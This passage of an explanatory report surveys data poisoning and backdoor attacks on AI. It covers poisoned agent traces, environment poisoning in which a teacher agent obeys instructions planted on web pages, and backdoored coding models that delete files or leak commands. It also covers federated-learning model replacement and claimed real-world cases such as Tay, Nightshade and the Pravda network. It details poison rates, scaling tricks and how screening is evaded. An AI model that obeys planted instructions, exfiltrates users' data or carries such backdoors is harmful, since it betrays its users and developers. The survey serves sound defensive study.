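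The poisoned agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean data, so a developer who measured only task success would have missed the poisoning. Four off-the-shelf safety classifiers also screened the data poorly before training. The most sensitive one caught 7.5% of the poisoned web examples and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the clean ones. On the shop data, it caught 7.8% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 51.8% of the clean ones, because ordinary shop tasks involve addresses and card numbers.

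These classifiers look for harmful content, but sending a customer's details to another server can be a normal part of an agent's job. A more specific check might work better. For instance, a developer could list every outside address the recorded agents had sent data to and look up the unfamiliar ones.

The attack in *Malice in Agentland* requires someone to put the trigger in the agent's input. *Poison with Style* (2026) avoids this by using a coding style as the trigger, so a programmer who happens to write in that style gets insecure code from the poisoned model. Half the samples in the attack's fine-tuning set are poisoned. If a developer mixed that set with other data, the poisoned share would fall and the attack might not work as well.

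### When clean data strengthens the poison

A developer might test a downloaded dataset by training a small model on it and checking how the model behaves. Clarke and colleagues found that this test can miss a backdoor that appears when the developer adds the rest of the training data.

In their main experiment, the researchers told an 8-billion-parameter model to answer only in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. Every request included the same user name, which served as the trigger. The replies contained only numbers. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these examples, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the model had written without the German instruction, in response to requests that didn't include the name. After training on the mixture, the model answered 72% of ordinary questions in German if they included the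 name, and none if they didn't.

The extra training time didn't cause this, because training on the poisoned examples alone for as many steps had no effect. When the researchers kept the total at 30,000 examples and varied the proportion of poisoned data, the backdoor was strongest, at 58.7%, when 30% of the data was poisoned, and disappeared when all of it was.

Clarke and colleagues use a simple regression model to show how clean examples single out the trigger. It assumes that the task (continuing a list) is a more prominent feature than the trigger (the name), so poisoned examples alone link the behaviour mostly to the task. The share of the behaviour that the trained model shows when it sees the trigger is

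$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

where *n<sub>p</sub>* and *n<sub>c</sub>* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* is how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* express how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, and *c* is much larger. With the paper's illustrative values (*a* = 50, *c* = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to about 0.76, while any number of unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

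A similar effect occurred with harmful behaviour. Training only on examples of a model cheating on simple tasks, under an instruction that invited cheating, had little effect. Under that instruction, 6.7% of the trained model's answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When honest answers to similar tasks made up 80% of the training set, the figure was 15.7%. Data can therefore pass a safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

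An outsider can't choose the rest of a developer's data, but can copy the format of a dataset that the developer already uses. In the number experiment, an attacker needed about 500 malicious examples to poison the 8-billion-parameter model, regardless of the amount of clean data. The language-model experiments used only two small models and nearly always trained a small add-on instead of all the weights, so the effect may differ in larger training runs.

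### Owners of websites that agents visit

Developers increasingly collect traces by sending out a capable "teacher" agent and training a smaller "student" model on the record of what it did. Boisvert and colleagues showed that someone who controls a page or tool the teacher uses can poison the student's training data without ever touching the dataset. They call this environment poisoning:

1. The attacker puts instructions addressed to AI agents on a web page or in a tool's output.
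2. The teacher reads the instructions while doing an ordinary task and obeys them.
3. The developer's recording program saves the attacker's text and the teacher's malicious action as a training example.
4. The developer trains the student on it, and the student learns to obey similar text.

The developer therefore writes the poison into the dataset, and the attacker only needs the teacher model to visit a page containing the instructions and follow them. The attack can then affect every later user of the student model, whereas an ordinary prompt injection affects one session.

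A compromised logging tool produced 200 poisoned examples out of 4,000 in the shop tests, and compromised pages produced 1,242 out of 54,000 in the web tests. The web examples had also passed two automatic checks, in which one model inferred the goal of each recorded session and another judged whether the session made sense.

The attacker's instructions also served as the trigger, so the researchers checked whether the attack was more than ordinary prompt injection. The student models obeyed these instructions in 17% of shop tasks and 41% of web tasks before fine-tuning, and in 100% and 91.65% after training on the poisoned traces. Some of this increase may have come from fine-tuning in general rather than from the poisoned data. Before fine-tuning, the web student completed only 0.6% of its ordinary tasks, so it may have lacked the skill to carry out some of the malicious instructions. A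 student trained on clean traces would be a fairer comparison.

Screening caught more of this poison because the attacker's instructions appear in the saved trace. One classifier found 69.3% of the poisoned web examples with no false alarms. About 380 poisoned examples would remain. Boisvert and colleagues consider that more than enough because their poisoned-data attack began to work at 225, though its success rate at that point was barely above zero. The next figure they give is 99.1% at 454, so an attack with 380 examples could be weak or strong. In the shop data, the best classifier caught only 20.8% of the poison and flagged half of the clean examples.

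The teacher's resistance to prompt injection probably matters more than the screening. The web teacher was Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024. A teacher that ignored the injected instructions would produce no poisoned data, and the developer would record a useful example of an agent ignoring an attack.

The attacker also needs the teacher to encounter the planted text often enough, which the researchers could control but the owner of one website can't. To supply 1% of the examples, roughly what the web attack with poisoned data needed for near-certain success, a site would have to account for at least one in a hundred recorded steps. Few sites would if the agents browsed widely. The researchers imagine an attacker with a large pool of websites, and the maker of a popular tool might also be able to supply that many examples.

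### Publishers of downloadable models

Someone who publishes a model controls all of its training data. They can poison as much of it as they like, because the people who download the model never see the data. This matters because almost half the practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues fine-tuned a third-party model.

Fine-tuning on clean data may not remove the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues took heavily poisoned agents, with a poison rate of 50% for the shop agent and 25% for the web agent, and trained them further on clean examples. The attack still worked more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench, after up to 5,000 clean examples, and every time on WebArena. They also tried a detector that looks for unusual activity linked to the weight changes from fine-tuning. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all harmless WebArena tasks, so it was useless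 in practice.

When a second language model, GPT-5 mini, judged each action as the agent worked, it caught all the attacks on the web tasks without false alarms, but on the τ-Bench tasks it caught none and flagged 89% of harmless actions. The judge has to understand the whole job to know whether sending data somewhere is legitimate, and newer models may be better at that.

In *Trained to betray*, published in November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft drew attention to coding agents. They discuss how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can let an attacker run code on a victim's machine. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta*, published the same month, which describes a detailed experiment with poisoned checkpoints.

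In *Kerkoporta*, the attacker fine-tunes an open coding model, publishes it as an improved version and has no further control. The victim runs it in a harness, the program that passes text to the model and carries out its commands. Syros and colleagues tested backdoors that deleted the user's files, leaked their commands or gave the attacker access to their machine. They planted each one in models with 4 and 9 billion parameters.

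The training set combined about 2,400 correctly solved coding tasks with poisoned examples equal to 25% or 50% of that number. It also included a clean version of each poisoned example, so poison made up about 17% or 25% of the whole set. On tasks like those in training, the attacks succeeded at least 86% of the time at either rate. On five public code repositories outside the training data, average success was 33–63% at the lower rate and 84–95% at the higher one.

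This gap suggests that the 100 poisoned examples in *Malice in Agentland* might not be enough in practice. Boisvert and colleagues tested on new tasks, but in the same shop and web environments they had used for training. Syros and colleagues conclude that a reliable backdoor in a modern coding agent takes more than a few poisoned examples. That is a small obstacle for someone who publishes a whole model, since the supervised training ran on a single GPU and the later reinforcement learning on four.

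The poisoning also made the models worse at coding, which might have discouraged people from using them. The researchers repaired this with brief reinforcement learning. The table gives average scores on two coding benchmarks and the attack success rate for the backdoor that leaks commands.

| Model | Stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Original | 31.0% | 42.9% | – |
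| 4 billion | After poisoning | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| 4 billion | After 12 steps of reinforcement learning | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9 billion | Original | 40.9% | 54.3% | – |
| 9 billion | After poisoning | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| 9 billion | After 22 steps of reinforcement learning | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

According to the paper, poisoned models can outperform clean ones, which would give victims a reason to install them. This was true of the smaller model on one benchmark. The larger model scored below its original on both benchmarks, unless the runs that hit the time limit are excluded. The backdoor survived reinforcement learning, as Boisvert and colleagues had predicted for training that rewards only finished tasks. But the attacker ran that training, and only briefly. The backdoor might not survive if a victim trained the model for longer and penalized suspicious commands.

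A victim might also notice the attack by reading the model's written reasoning, because the poisoned models acknowledged the trigger before acting on it. When the researchers left this reasoning out of the poisoned examples, success on the unfamiliar repositories fell to 1% for the smaller model and zero for the larger. They cite other work in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked harmless, so checking the reasoning isn't a complete defence.

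The attack's success also depended on the harness. Syros and colleagues built the poisoned examples in Claude Code, where the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the smaller model. Unchanged, the attack succeeded 74% of the time in a harness called Pi and 37% in Codex. The researchers never uploaded the models, so they have no evidence of how many people would have installed one.

### Malicious files and learned behaviour

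News reports often call any tampered download "poisoned", even if nobody has altered any training data. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, describes two releases of a Microsoft package for building agents. Both contained ordinary malicious code that stole login credentials as soon as Python started, regardless of which model the developer used. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists such packages separately from backdoored models, and The Hacker News (2026) similarly distinguishes tampering with a model's code from tampering with its weights.

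A downloaded model usually comes with a template, a small file that formats the conversation before the model reads it. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) showed that an altered template can add hidden instructions when a certain phrase appears. The model then behaves as if it had been backdoored, but its weights are clean and anyone who reads the template can find the instructions. Nobody can inspect a learned backdoor this way, because it is stored in the weights, which are just numbers.

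An attacker can also put a backdoor in a model's weights without poisoning its training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that an attacker could do this to a capable agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. The technique needs no retraining, according to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Model publishers could therefore plant a backdoor with less effort than data poisoning takes, though Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents can detect the edits.

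People who download models can scan them for learned backdoors, with some success. AI News reports that a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models that researchers had trained to produce a fixed output after a trigger, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also recovered a working trigger for most models trained to write insecure code. At that detection rate, the scanner is useful to a company choosing a single download, but an attacker who publishes many poisoned models can expect some to pass.

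### Stronger effects and narrower access

Each poisoned example has far more effect in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 poisoned documents in pretraining to make an agent run a malicious command in about half of attempts. Boisvert and colleagues reached a 97% success rate with 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples. The models, behaviours and tests differed too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is so wide that fine-tuning almost certainly needs less poison. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments also support this conclusion.

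Whether this makes fine-tuning the more practical target depends on the victim. A small company that downloads datasets and models from strangers is exposed to attackers who have no special access. These attackers still need the company to choose their upload over thousands of others, just as an attacker who poisons a web page needs that page to be included in the training data. A company that uses only well-known publishers is considerably less likely to choose a malicious upload.

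A leading AI laboratory trains its own models, so an attacker would probably have to go through its contractors, its users or the websites its agents visit. Neither Boisvert and colleagues nor Syros and colleagues tested their attacks against a laboratory's review process. To judge how well such review protects a laboratory, outsiders would need to know how many examples one contractor supplies, what share of them a second person reads, which user conversations enter training, and how many recorded traces come from any one site.

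## Are poisoning attacks on federated learning realistic?

In federated learning, many devices or organisations train a shared model without handing over their data. The developer therefore can't review the training examples, and every participant can alter some of them. Google uses the method for next-word prediction in its phone keyboard, Gboard, and Apple uses it for speech recognition in Siri. Many published attacks assume that the attacker controls a large share of the participants. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) points out that controlling 25% of Gboard's roughly one billion installations would mean controlling 250 million phones.

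### How one participant can override the average

The standard method is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Each round of training has four steps:

1. A server picks a random set of participants, called clients, and sends them the current model.
2. Each client trains the model on its own data.
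3. Each client sends back an update, which is the change that training made to the model's parameters.
4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data, and applies the result to the shared model.

In symbols,

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S} \frac{n_k}{n_S}\,(w_k - w_t)$$

where *w<sub>t</sub>* is the shared model in round *t*, *S* is the set of selected clients, *w<sub>k</sub>* is client *k*'s version after local training, *n<sub>k</sub>* is the number of examples that client holds, and *n<sub>S</sub>* is the total for the set.

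If 100 clients hold equal amounts of data, each one's update counts for 1% of the average. But an attacker can magnify an update before sending it. Suppose client *a* wants the next shared model to be a backdoored model *X*. Late in training, the honest updates mostly cancel out, so the attacker submits

$$w_a = w_t + \frac{n_S}{n_a}\,(X - w_t)$$

The server multiplies this change by *n<sub>a</sub>*/*n<sub>S</sub>*, which cancels the attacker's factor, so the new shared model is approximately *X*. With 100 equally weighted clients, the attacker has to magnify the change by a factor of 100.

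In model poisoning, the attacker sends an update that ordinary training would never produce. Doing this on a real phone requires breaking its security and taking control of the training software. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the examples on the phone, for instance by typing misleading text, and the normal software computes the update. This takes much less access, but the attacker can't choose the update directly or see the model.

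### The first backdoor attacks

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) called the scaled update "model replacement". Their attacker fully controls a few participants, including their data, training settings and final updates, but has no influence over the server or the other participants. In one test, about 80,000 Reddit users stood in for phone owners, and the server picked 100 of them per round to train a next-word predictor. The attacker wanted the model to complete a chosen phrase with a chosen word.

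When the server picked one malicious client in one round, the backdoor worked almost every time immediately afterwards, then gradually faded. Data poisoning under the same conditions failed. An attacker who controlled 8 of the 80,000 participants (0.01%) achieved an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. To match that rate with data poisoning, the attacker needed 400 participants according to the paper's introduction, but about 2,000 (2.5%) according to its results section.

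Eight participants were enough partly because the server picked from a fairly small population. In 100 rounds it made 10,000 selections, so an attacker who controlled 0.01% of the participants had about a 63% chance of having at least one of them picked.

The server can also easily limit a magnified update. When it capped the size of each update and added a little random noise, the attacker needed to control about 5% of the clients in a round to keep the backdoor effective.

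### How many devices could an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argue that a realistic attacker controls at most 0.1% of devices for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. Earlier papers on attacks that lower a model's accuracy had assumed the attacker controlled 20–50%, in simulations with 50 to 100 clients. These shares are inflated, much like the poison rates in work on centralised training.

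The lower limits come from surveys of the field and discussions among experts, not from measurements of compromised phones. The argument for them is mainly about cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and unlock them, rent a network of hijacked devices, or hide malicious code in a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade anti-malware checks and keep up with changes to the target app. Someone with that much access could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. An insider at the app's developer might reach a much larger share of devices, but could probably control the server too.

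The table applies these shares to a service with ten million devices. If the attacker controls a share *p* and the server picks *n* clients at random, the chance that it picks at least one malicious client is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Share controlled | Devices | Cost at $25 each | Chance per round, 50 clients picked | Chance per round, 5,000 clients picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000,000 | $50 million | over 99.99% | almost 100% |
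| 1% | 100,000 | $2.5 million | 39.5% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | $250,000 | 4.9% | 99.3% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | $25,000 | 0.5% | 39.3% |

Random client selection makes malicious updates rare but doesn't prevent them. Shejwalkar and colleagues picked 25 or 50 clients per round in their tests, but say that production systems can pick up to 5,000. Even with 50, an attacker who controls 0.01% of devices has a 92% chance of having at least one of them picked in 500 rounds.

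### Attacks at realistic rates

Shejwalkar and colleagues then tested attacks meant to lower a model's overall accuracy. They reran three model-poisoning attacks. One adds small amounts of noise to an average of honest updates, and the other two push that average in a harmful direction as far as the server's defence allows. They also designed a stronger version, which trains the model to make more errors, then shrinks the update to get past the defence. For data poisoning, they flipped the labels on each malicious client's examples and added many more mislabelled ones.

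The table gives the accuracy they report in their introduction for plain averaging with no defence.

| Dataset | Clients | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

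They conclude that even undefended federated learning is highly robust. That seems too strong for model poisoning, which lowered accuracy by 10 points on FEMNIST and 9 on Purchase. Elsewhere they call a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant for a commercial service. They also report different losses for FEMNIST in their results section, about 2 points from model poisoning and 5 from data poisoning. The CIFAR-10 figure can't describe a fixed group of malicious devices, because 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client.

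The evidence of robustness is much stronger for systems with a simple defence. In norm-bounding, the server shrinks any update above a chosen maximum size down to that maximum. This takes about as much computation as plain averaging and removes the advantage of magnifying an update. At the realistic rates, no attack lowered accuracy by more than about one point against norm-bounding or two defences that need more computation. When 0.1% of clients sent poisoned updates for 5,000 rounds, accuracy fell by less than 5 points with norm-bounding and did not fall with the other two.

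Capping the amount of data each client can contribute also worked well against data poisoning. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, the attacks had a negligible effect even when 1% of clients were malicious and each used 1,000 times as much data as an average client.

Cao and Gong (*MPAF*, 2022) object that security depends on the worst case. If the server happens to pick a malicious client near the end of training, the final model may be badly damaged. Shejwalkar and colleagues would miss this in their tests because they recorded the highest accuracy a model reached in any round. A developer who tests each version before releasing it could go back to an earlier version, so the objection matters most for services that update their models without such a check.

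### Backdoors on rare inputs

A check on overall accuracy wouldn't catch a backdoor on unusual inputs, because the backdoor barely affects that accuracy. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) studied backdoors on inputs that honest clients are unlikely to hold, so few honest updates contradict them. In one test, the attacker labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks.

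The attack worked when 0.5–1% of clients were malicious, which would be 50,000 to 100,000 devices in a service with ten million. Data poisoning alone got past a limit on update size, but defences that discard unusual updates mostly stopped it on image data. Those defences also discarded updates from honest clients who had correctly labelled pictures of the planes used in the attack.

In most of these tests of defences, one malicious client took part every ten rounds, alongside nine honest ones, supplying 1% of all updates. The researchers also tried attacks as rare as once every 100 rounds, and report that the attacker could still insert the backdoor slowly if training lasted long enough. With ten clients per round, an attack every 100 rounds makes up 0.1% of updates, the same as the realistic limit for data poisoning.

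The reassuring results of Shejwalkar and colleagues don't cover these attacks, because the researchers tested only attacks on overall accuracy. They acknowledge in an appendix that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor despite strong defences. A backdoor on rare inputs is therefore the more plausible threat to a large phone service, although it affects few users.

### Fake phones

The cost estimates assume that the attacker has to take over real devices. Cao and Gong's attacker instead runs software that imitates several phones on one computer. Imitation phones also remove the main obstacle to model poisoning, because the attacker controls everything on them.

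The fake clients need no real data. The attacker chooses a useless model *w*′, such as one with random parameters, and in every round the fake clients send the update *λ*(*w*′ − *w<sub>t</sub>*), which pulls the shared model *w<sub>t</sub>* towards *w*′, with the factor *λ* magnifying the pull. On the Purchase data, 10% fake clients lowered accuracy by 32%, even though the server discarded the most extreme values of each parameter before averaging.

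Whether anyone could register that many fakes depends on the service. An attack on a service with ten million genuine users would need about a million fakes. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems block mass registration, and say that a company that can't block it should fix that before using federated learning. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) agree that large numbers of fakes couldn't get into Gboard or Siri, but think they might get into apps built on less secure third-party software.

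They also tested a mixed attack, in which the attacker takes over a few real devices and trains an image generator on their data. The fake clients then use the generated images to craft more damaging updates. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious clients and a server that used the median of each parameter instead of the average.

| Attack | Real devices taken over | Fake clients | Assumed cost | Accuracy |
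|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real devices only | 200 | 0 | $20,000 | 10.6% |
| Mixed | 1 | 249 | $250 | 13.3% |
| Fake clients only | 0 | 251 | $251 | 32.8% |

Random guessing would score 10%, so the mixed attack did almost as much damage as the one that cost 80 times more. The prices are based on the assumptions that each hijacked device costs $1 and that one in a hundred of them has the target app. They also apply to a service with about 1,000 users. If a service had ten million genuine users, an attacker would need 2.5 million fake ones to make up 20% of the total.

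### Hospitals and banks

Some federations have only a few large members, and the server includes all of them in every round. If five hospitals hold equal amounts of data, each supplies 20% of the average, which is more than an attacker could plausibly control among phone users. A hospital with half of the data would supply 50%, because federated averaging weights each member by the amount of data it holds.

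Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical in federated learning between organisations, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. An attacker would have to stay inside a bank's systems throughout training, whereas most data breaches are brief thefts. To test data poisoning, they simulated 50 equal-sized organisations in which a small percentage of the customers supplied bad data. Accuracy didn't fall, whether the malicious customers were spread out or all belonged to one organisation.

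This is good evidence about malicious customers in large federations, but it doesn't address a corrupt member of a small one. One organisation among 50 supplies 2% of the data, while each of the five hospitals supplies 20%. The tests also left out backdoors and poisoned examples with correct labels. Contracts give a hospital good reason not to cheat, but they don't stop a dishonest employee from altering its records, and other members can't inspect those records. So it is realistic to assume that an attacker controls 20% of the data in a small federation if a dishonest insider is a realistic threat.

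### Tests under more realistic conditions

In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six backdoor attacks in simulations designed to resemble real deployments. The server picked 10 of 100 clients at random each round, and 1–10% of all clients were malicious. Devices differed in speed, data and network connection, and some failed to return their updates. The attackers couldn't magnify their updates, and the server had no defence against poisoning.

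Several attacks worked almost every time on many of the datasets under the usual idealised conditions, but results varied widely under the more realistic ones. Several attacks still did well on images and text. On one tabular dataset, the rare-input attack remained effective while three others did much worse. Adding malicious clients didn't always make an attack more successful. On another tabular dataset, one attack succeeded only at a setting where the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed, which a developer would notice.

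Chen and colleagues averaged attack success over the last tenth of training, because a backdoor can work in one round and fail in the next. This is a better measure than success in the final round alone. But even their lowest share of malicious clients, 1%, is ten times the realistic limit for data poisoning on phones. They had only 100 clients, so 1% is a single attacker, whom the server picks about once every ten rounds.

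*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes slow poisoning over several rounds as more realistic than model replacement. Slow poisoning avoids a conspicuous update, but it requires the server to pick the attacker's clients repeatedly. If the attacker controls 0.01% of devices and the server samples 50 clients per round, it would pick one of the attacker's about once every 200 rounds, and honest updates in between could erase the backdoor.

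Developers may not be using the defences that make large services robust. Chen and colleagues list 14 federated-learning platforms from companies and universities, only three of which include a defence designed against poisoning. However, 12 of the 14 offer differential privacy, a technique for hiding any one participant's data. When a developer applies it to whole participants, it caps the size of each update, which is also the main way norm-bounding protects against poisoning.

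## Have deployed models been poisoned, and would an attacker choose this method?

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far, usually on models they had trained themselves. A case counts as a confirmed poisoning of a deployed model only if someone changed the training data in order to change the model, and the model that people used behaved differently as a result. Several well-known incidents meet one of these conditions, but no public case from 2025 or 2026 clearly meets both.

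### Spam filters, malware scanners and Tay

A spam filter that learns from its users lets spammers tamper with its training data, because they can open accounts and mark their own messages as "not spam". Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes this from experience at Google. The most common poisoning attack Bursztein observed was model skewing, in which attackers pollute the training data to shift the boundary between what the classifier accepts and what it blocks. Bursztein counted at least four large attempts on Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. These attempts on a deployed system are well documented, but Bursztein didn't report how much extra spam got through.

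Such attempts can work if nobody defends against them. In a 2008 experiment, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes filter useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. They also designed an attack that stopped a victim from receiving particular legitimate emails. A provider can make this harder by not letting users set the labels. According to Kaspersky's research site, Securelist, the company labels the training data for one of its models with the verdicts of its existing anti-spam engine. A spammer can still get messages into that data, but has to fool the engine to get them mislabeled.

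The security organisation MITRE lists a 2020 case involving malware scanners in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Someone used a program to produce many altered copies of one ransomware sample and uploaded them to a virus-sharing platform. Several antivirus vendors then classified the copies as ransomware, although most of them wouldn't run. The copies resembled the original, so a scanner might have flagged them without any retraining. Nobody established what the uploader wanted.

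Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the most famous supposed case of a deployed model being poisoned. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack by some of those users. But some of the worst posts came from a feature that repeated whatever a user typed, which requires no learning. Microsoft hasn't published enough detail to show which other posts, if any, came from a change in the model. Tay was therefore deliberately manipulated, but the evidence that its training changed is weak.

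### Artists who poison their own pictures

In *Nightshade* (2023), Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago describe a tool that artists can use to poison image generators, making a generator learn the wrong meaning for a word such as "dog". *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the tool first generates a picture of something unrelated, such as a cat. It then changes the pixels of a dog picture slightly, so that people still see a dog but the features a model learns from resemble the cat's. This is close to the feature collision attack on classifiers.

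In tests, fewer than 100 poisoned images were enough to change what a model drew for one word. The attack needs so few because even a huge dataset may contain few pictures of any one concept. Poisoning "dog" also affected related words, such as "puppy" and "wolf".

The threat model is more plausible than most in this field. The artist controls the image and its caption, posts both as usual, and needs no access to the developer's systems. But the attack works only if the developer collects the pictures and trains a new model on them without removing the changes. In 2025, Foerster and colleagues presented LightShed, a program that detected Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy and could largely remove the poison. A developer who used such a program could collect the pictures with little harm to the new model.

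No one has shown that Nightshade changed a commercial image generator. Its stated aim is to raise the cost of training on unlicensed pictures, which it could do without breaking a model if developers had to pay for extra screening or chose to license images instead.

### False answers from planted pages

Many reports of poisoned chatbots involve retrieval. When a chatbot with web search receives a question, a program fetches relevant pages and adds their text to the model's input. Some researchers use the term "RAG poisoning", after retrieval-augmented generation, when a false page changes the answer. The model's parameters stay the same, so this is not data poisoning in the sense of changing what a model learns.

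In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist falsely said that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. Members of the Reddit group r/poisonai had invented the story. According to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, the group started in January 2026, had 45,000 subscribers and posted absurd claims to get AI models to repeat them. A page presented as news from "WKNA49" also carried the rabies story. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited that page and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo blamed deliberate trickery and fixed the result.

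The evidence suggests that DuckDuckGo's false answer about Trump's death came from retrieval, although an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) attributes it to data poisoning. DuckDuckGo's help page explains that Search Assist looks for relevant content on the web and writes a short answer from it, with links to one or two sources. The dates also fit retrieval. The false story put Trump's death on 7 June, and *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) reported the answer on 25 June. Dellinger also lists the models behind the company's AI tools, some of which, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku and gpt-oss-120b, came out in 2025, before the Reddit group existed.

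The posts could still enter the training data of later models. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026), Reddit said it had taken no action against the group because its content was clearly satire. But Trump is among the most written-about people in the world, so the jokes would be a tiny share of the training text about him.

In another case, a journalist falsely claimed on a web page to be an exceptional hot-dog eater, and ChatGPT and Google's AI tools repeated the claim within a day. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) discusses the case, and its title implies that the models learned the claim in training. The chatbots almost certainly retrieved the page instead, because no developer trains a new model on a web page and releases it within a day.

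### The Pravda network

The best-known allegation that a state is poisoning language models concerns a network of pro-Russian websites. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the French government agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 sites in February 2024, now usually called the Pravda network, and later investigations found that they published over 3.6 million articles that year. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites mostly copy Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. Because the sites seemed of little use to human readers, the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, suggested that they were meant to influence AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

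NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, then tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. infoDOCKET's *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33.55% of answers, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no real response in 18.22%. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes NewsGuard as saying that the network infiltrates the chatbots' "retrieved data", although the article's headline presents this as an attack on training data.

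Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts and for choosing obscure questions designed to get past safety filters. Working from two countries, they put 13 questions to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), nearly all from Microsoft's Copilot, and only four answers used the links to support a falsehood. Almost all the links appeared in answers to questions about details that only Pravda sites covered.

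Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. This explains why a search program would choose a Pravda page, but it doesn't rule out a deliberate campaign, because propagandists can look for such subjects or invent them. The study also can't show where the other 17 false answers came from. To test for training poisoning, auditors would need to turn off web search and compare models trained before and after the articles appeared.

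Results from 2026 depend heavily on the questions asked. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested models on subjects chosen for having little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false Kremlin-aligned claims in about 70% of their answers on contested subjects (128 answers each). This is strong evidence that planted pages can influence a model's answers when other coverage is scarce, but it doesn't estimate how often ordinary users see such claims.

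*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study from a NATO-accredited research centre, analysed 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants around Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Most of these citations were to overt Russian state media and institutions, and only 1% were to the Pravda network. Citations to hostile-state sources were also most common on well-documented subjects, so data voids can't be the whole explanation.

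The researchers blame the assistants' choice of sources more than coordinated interference, partly because the share of hostile sources didn't rise before the election. The lack of a rise is weak evidence on its own, since a network that publishes all year needn't publish more before a vote. The 1% figure is better evidence that the Pravda sites had little influence on these answers. None of this shows whether the sites' articles affected what the models had learned.

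Some developers already filter their training data without waiting for proof of poisoning. *TildeOpen LLM* describes removing propaganda from a multilingual model's Russian training data, including everything from the Pravda sites. If other developers do the same, the network's articles can influence a model only after spreading to other websites.

### State media that models have learned from

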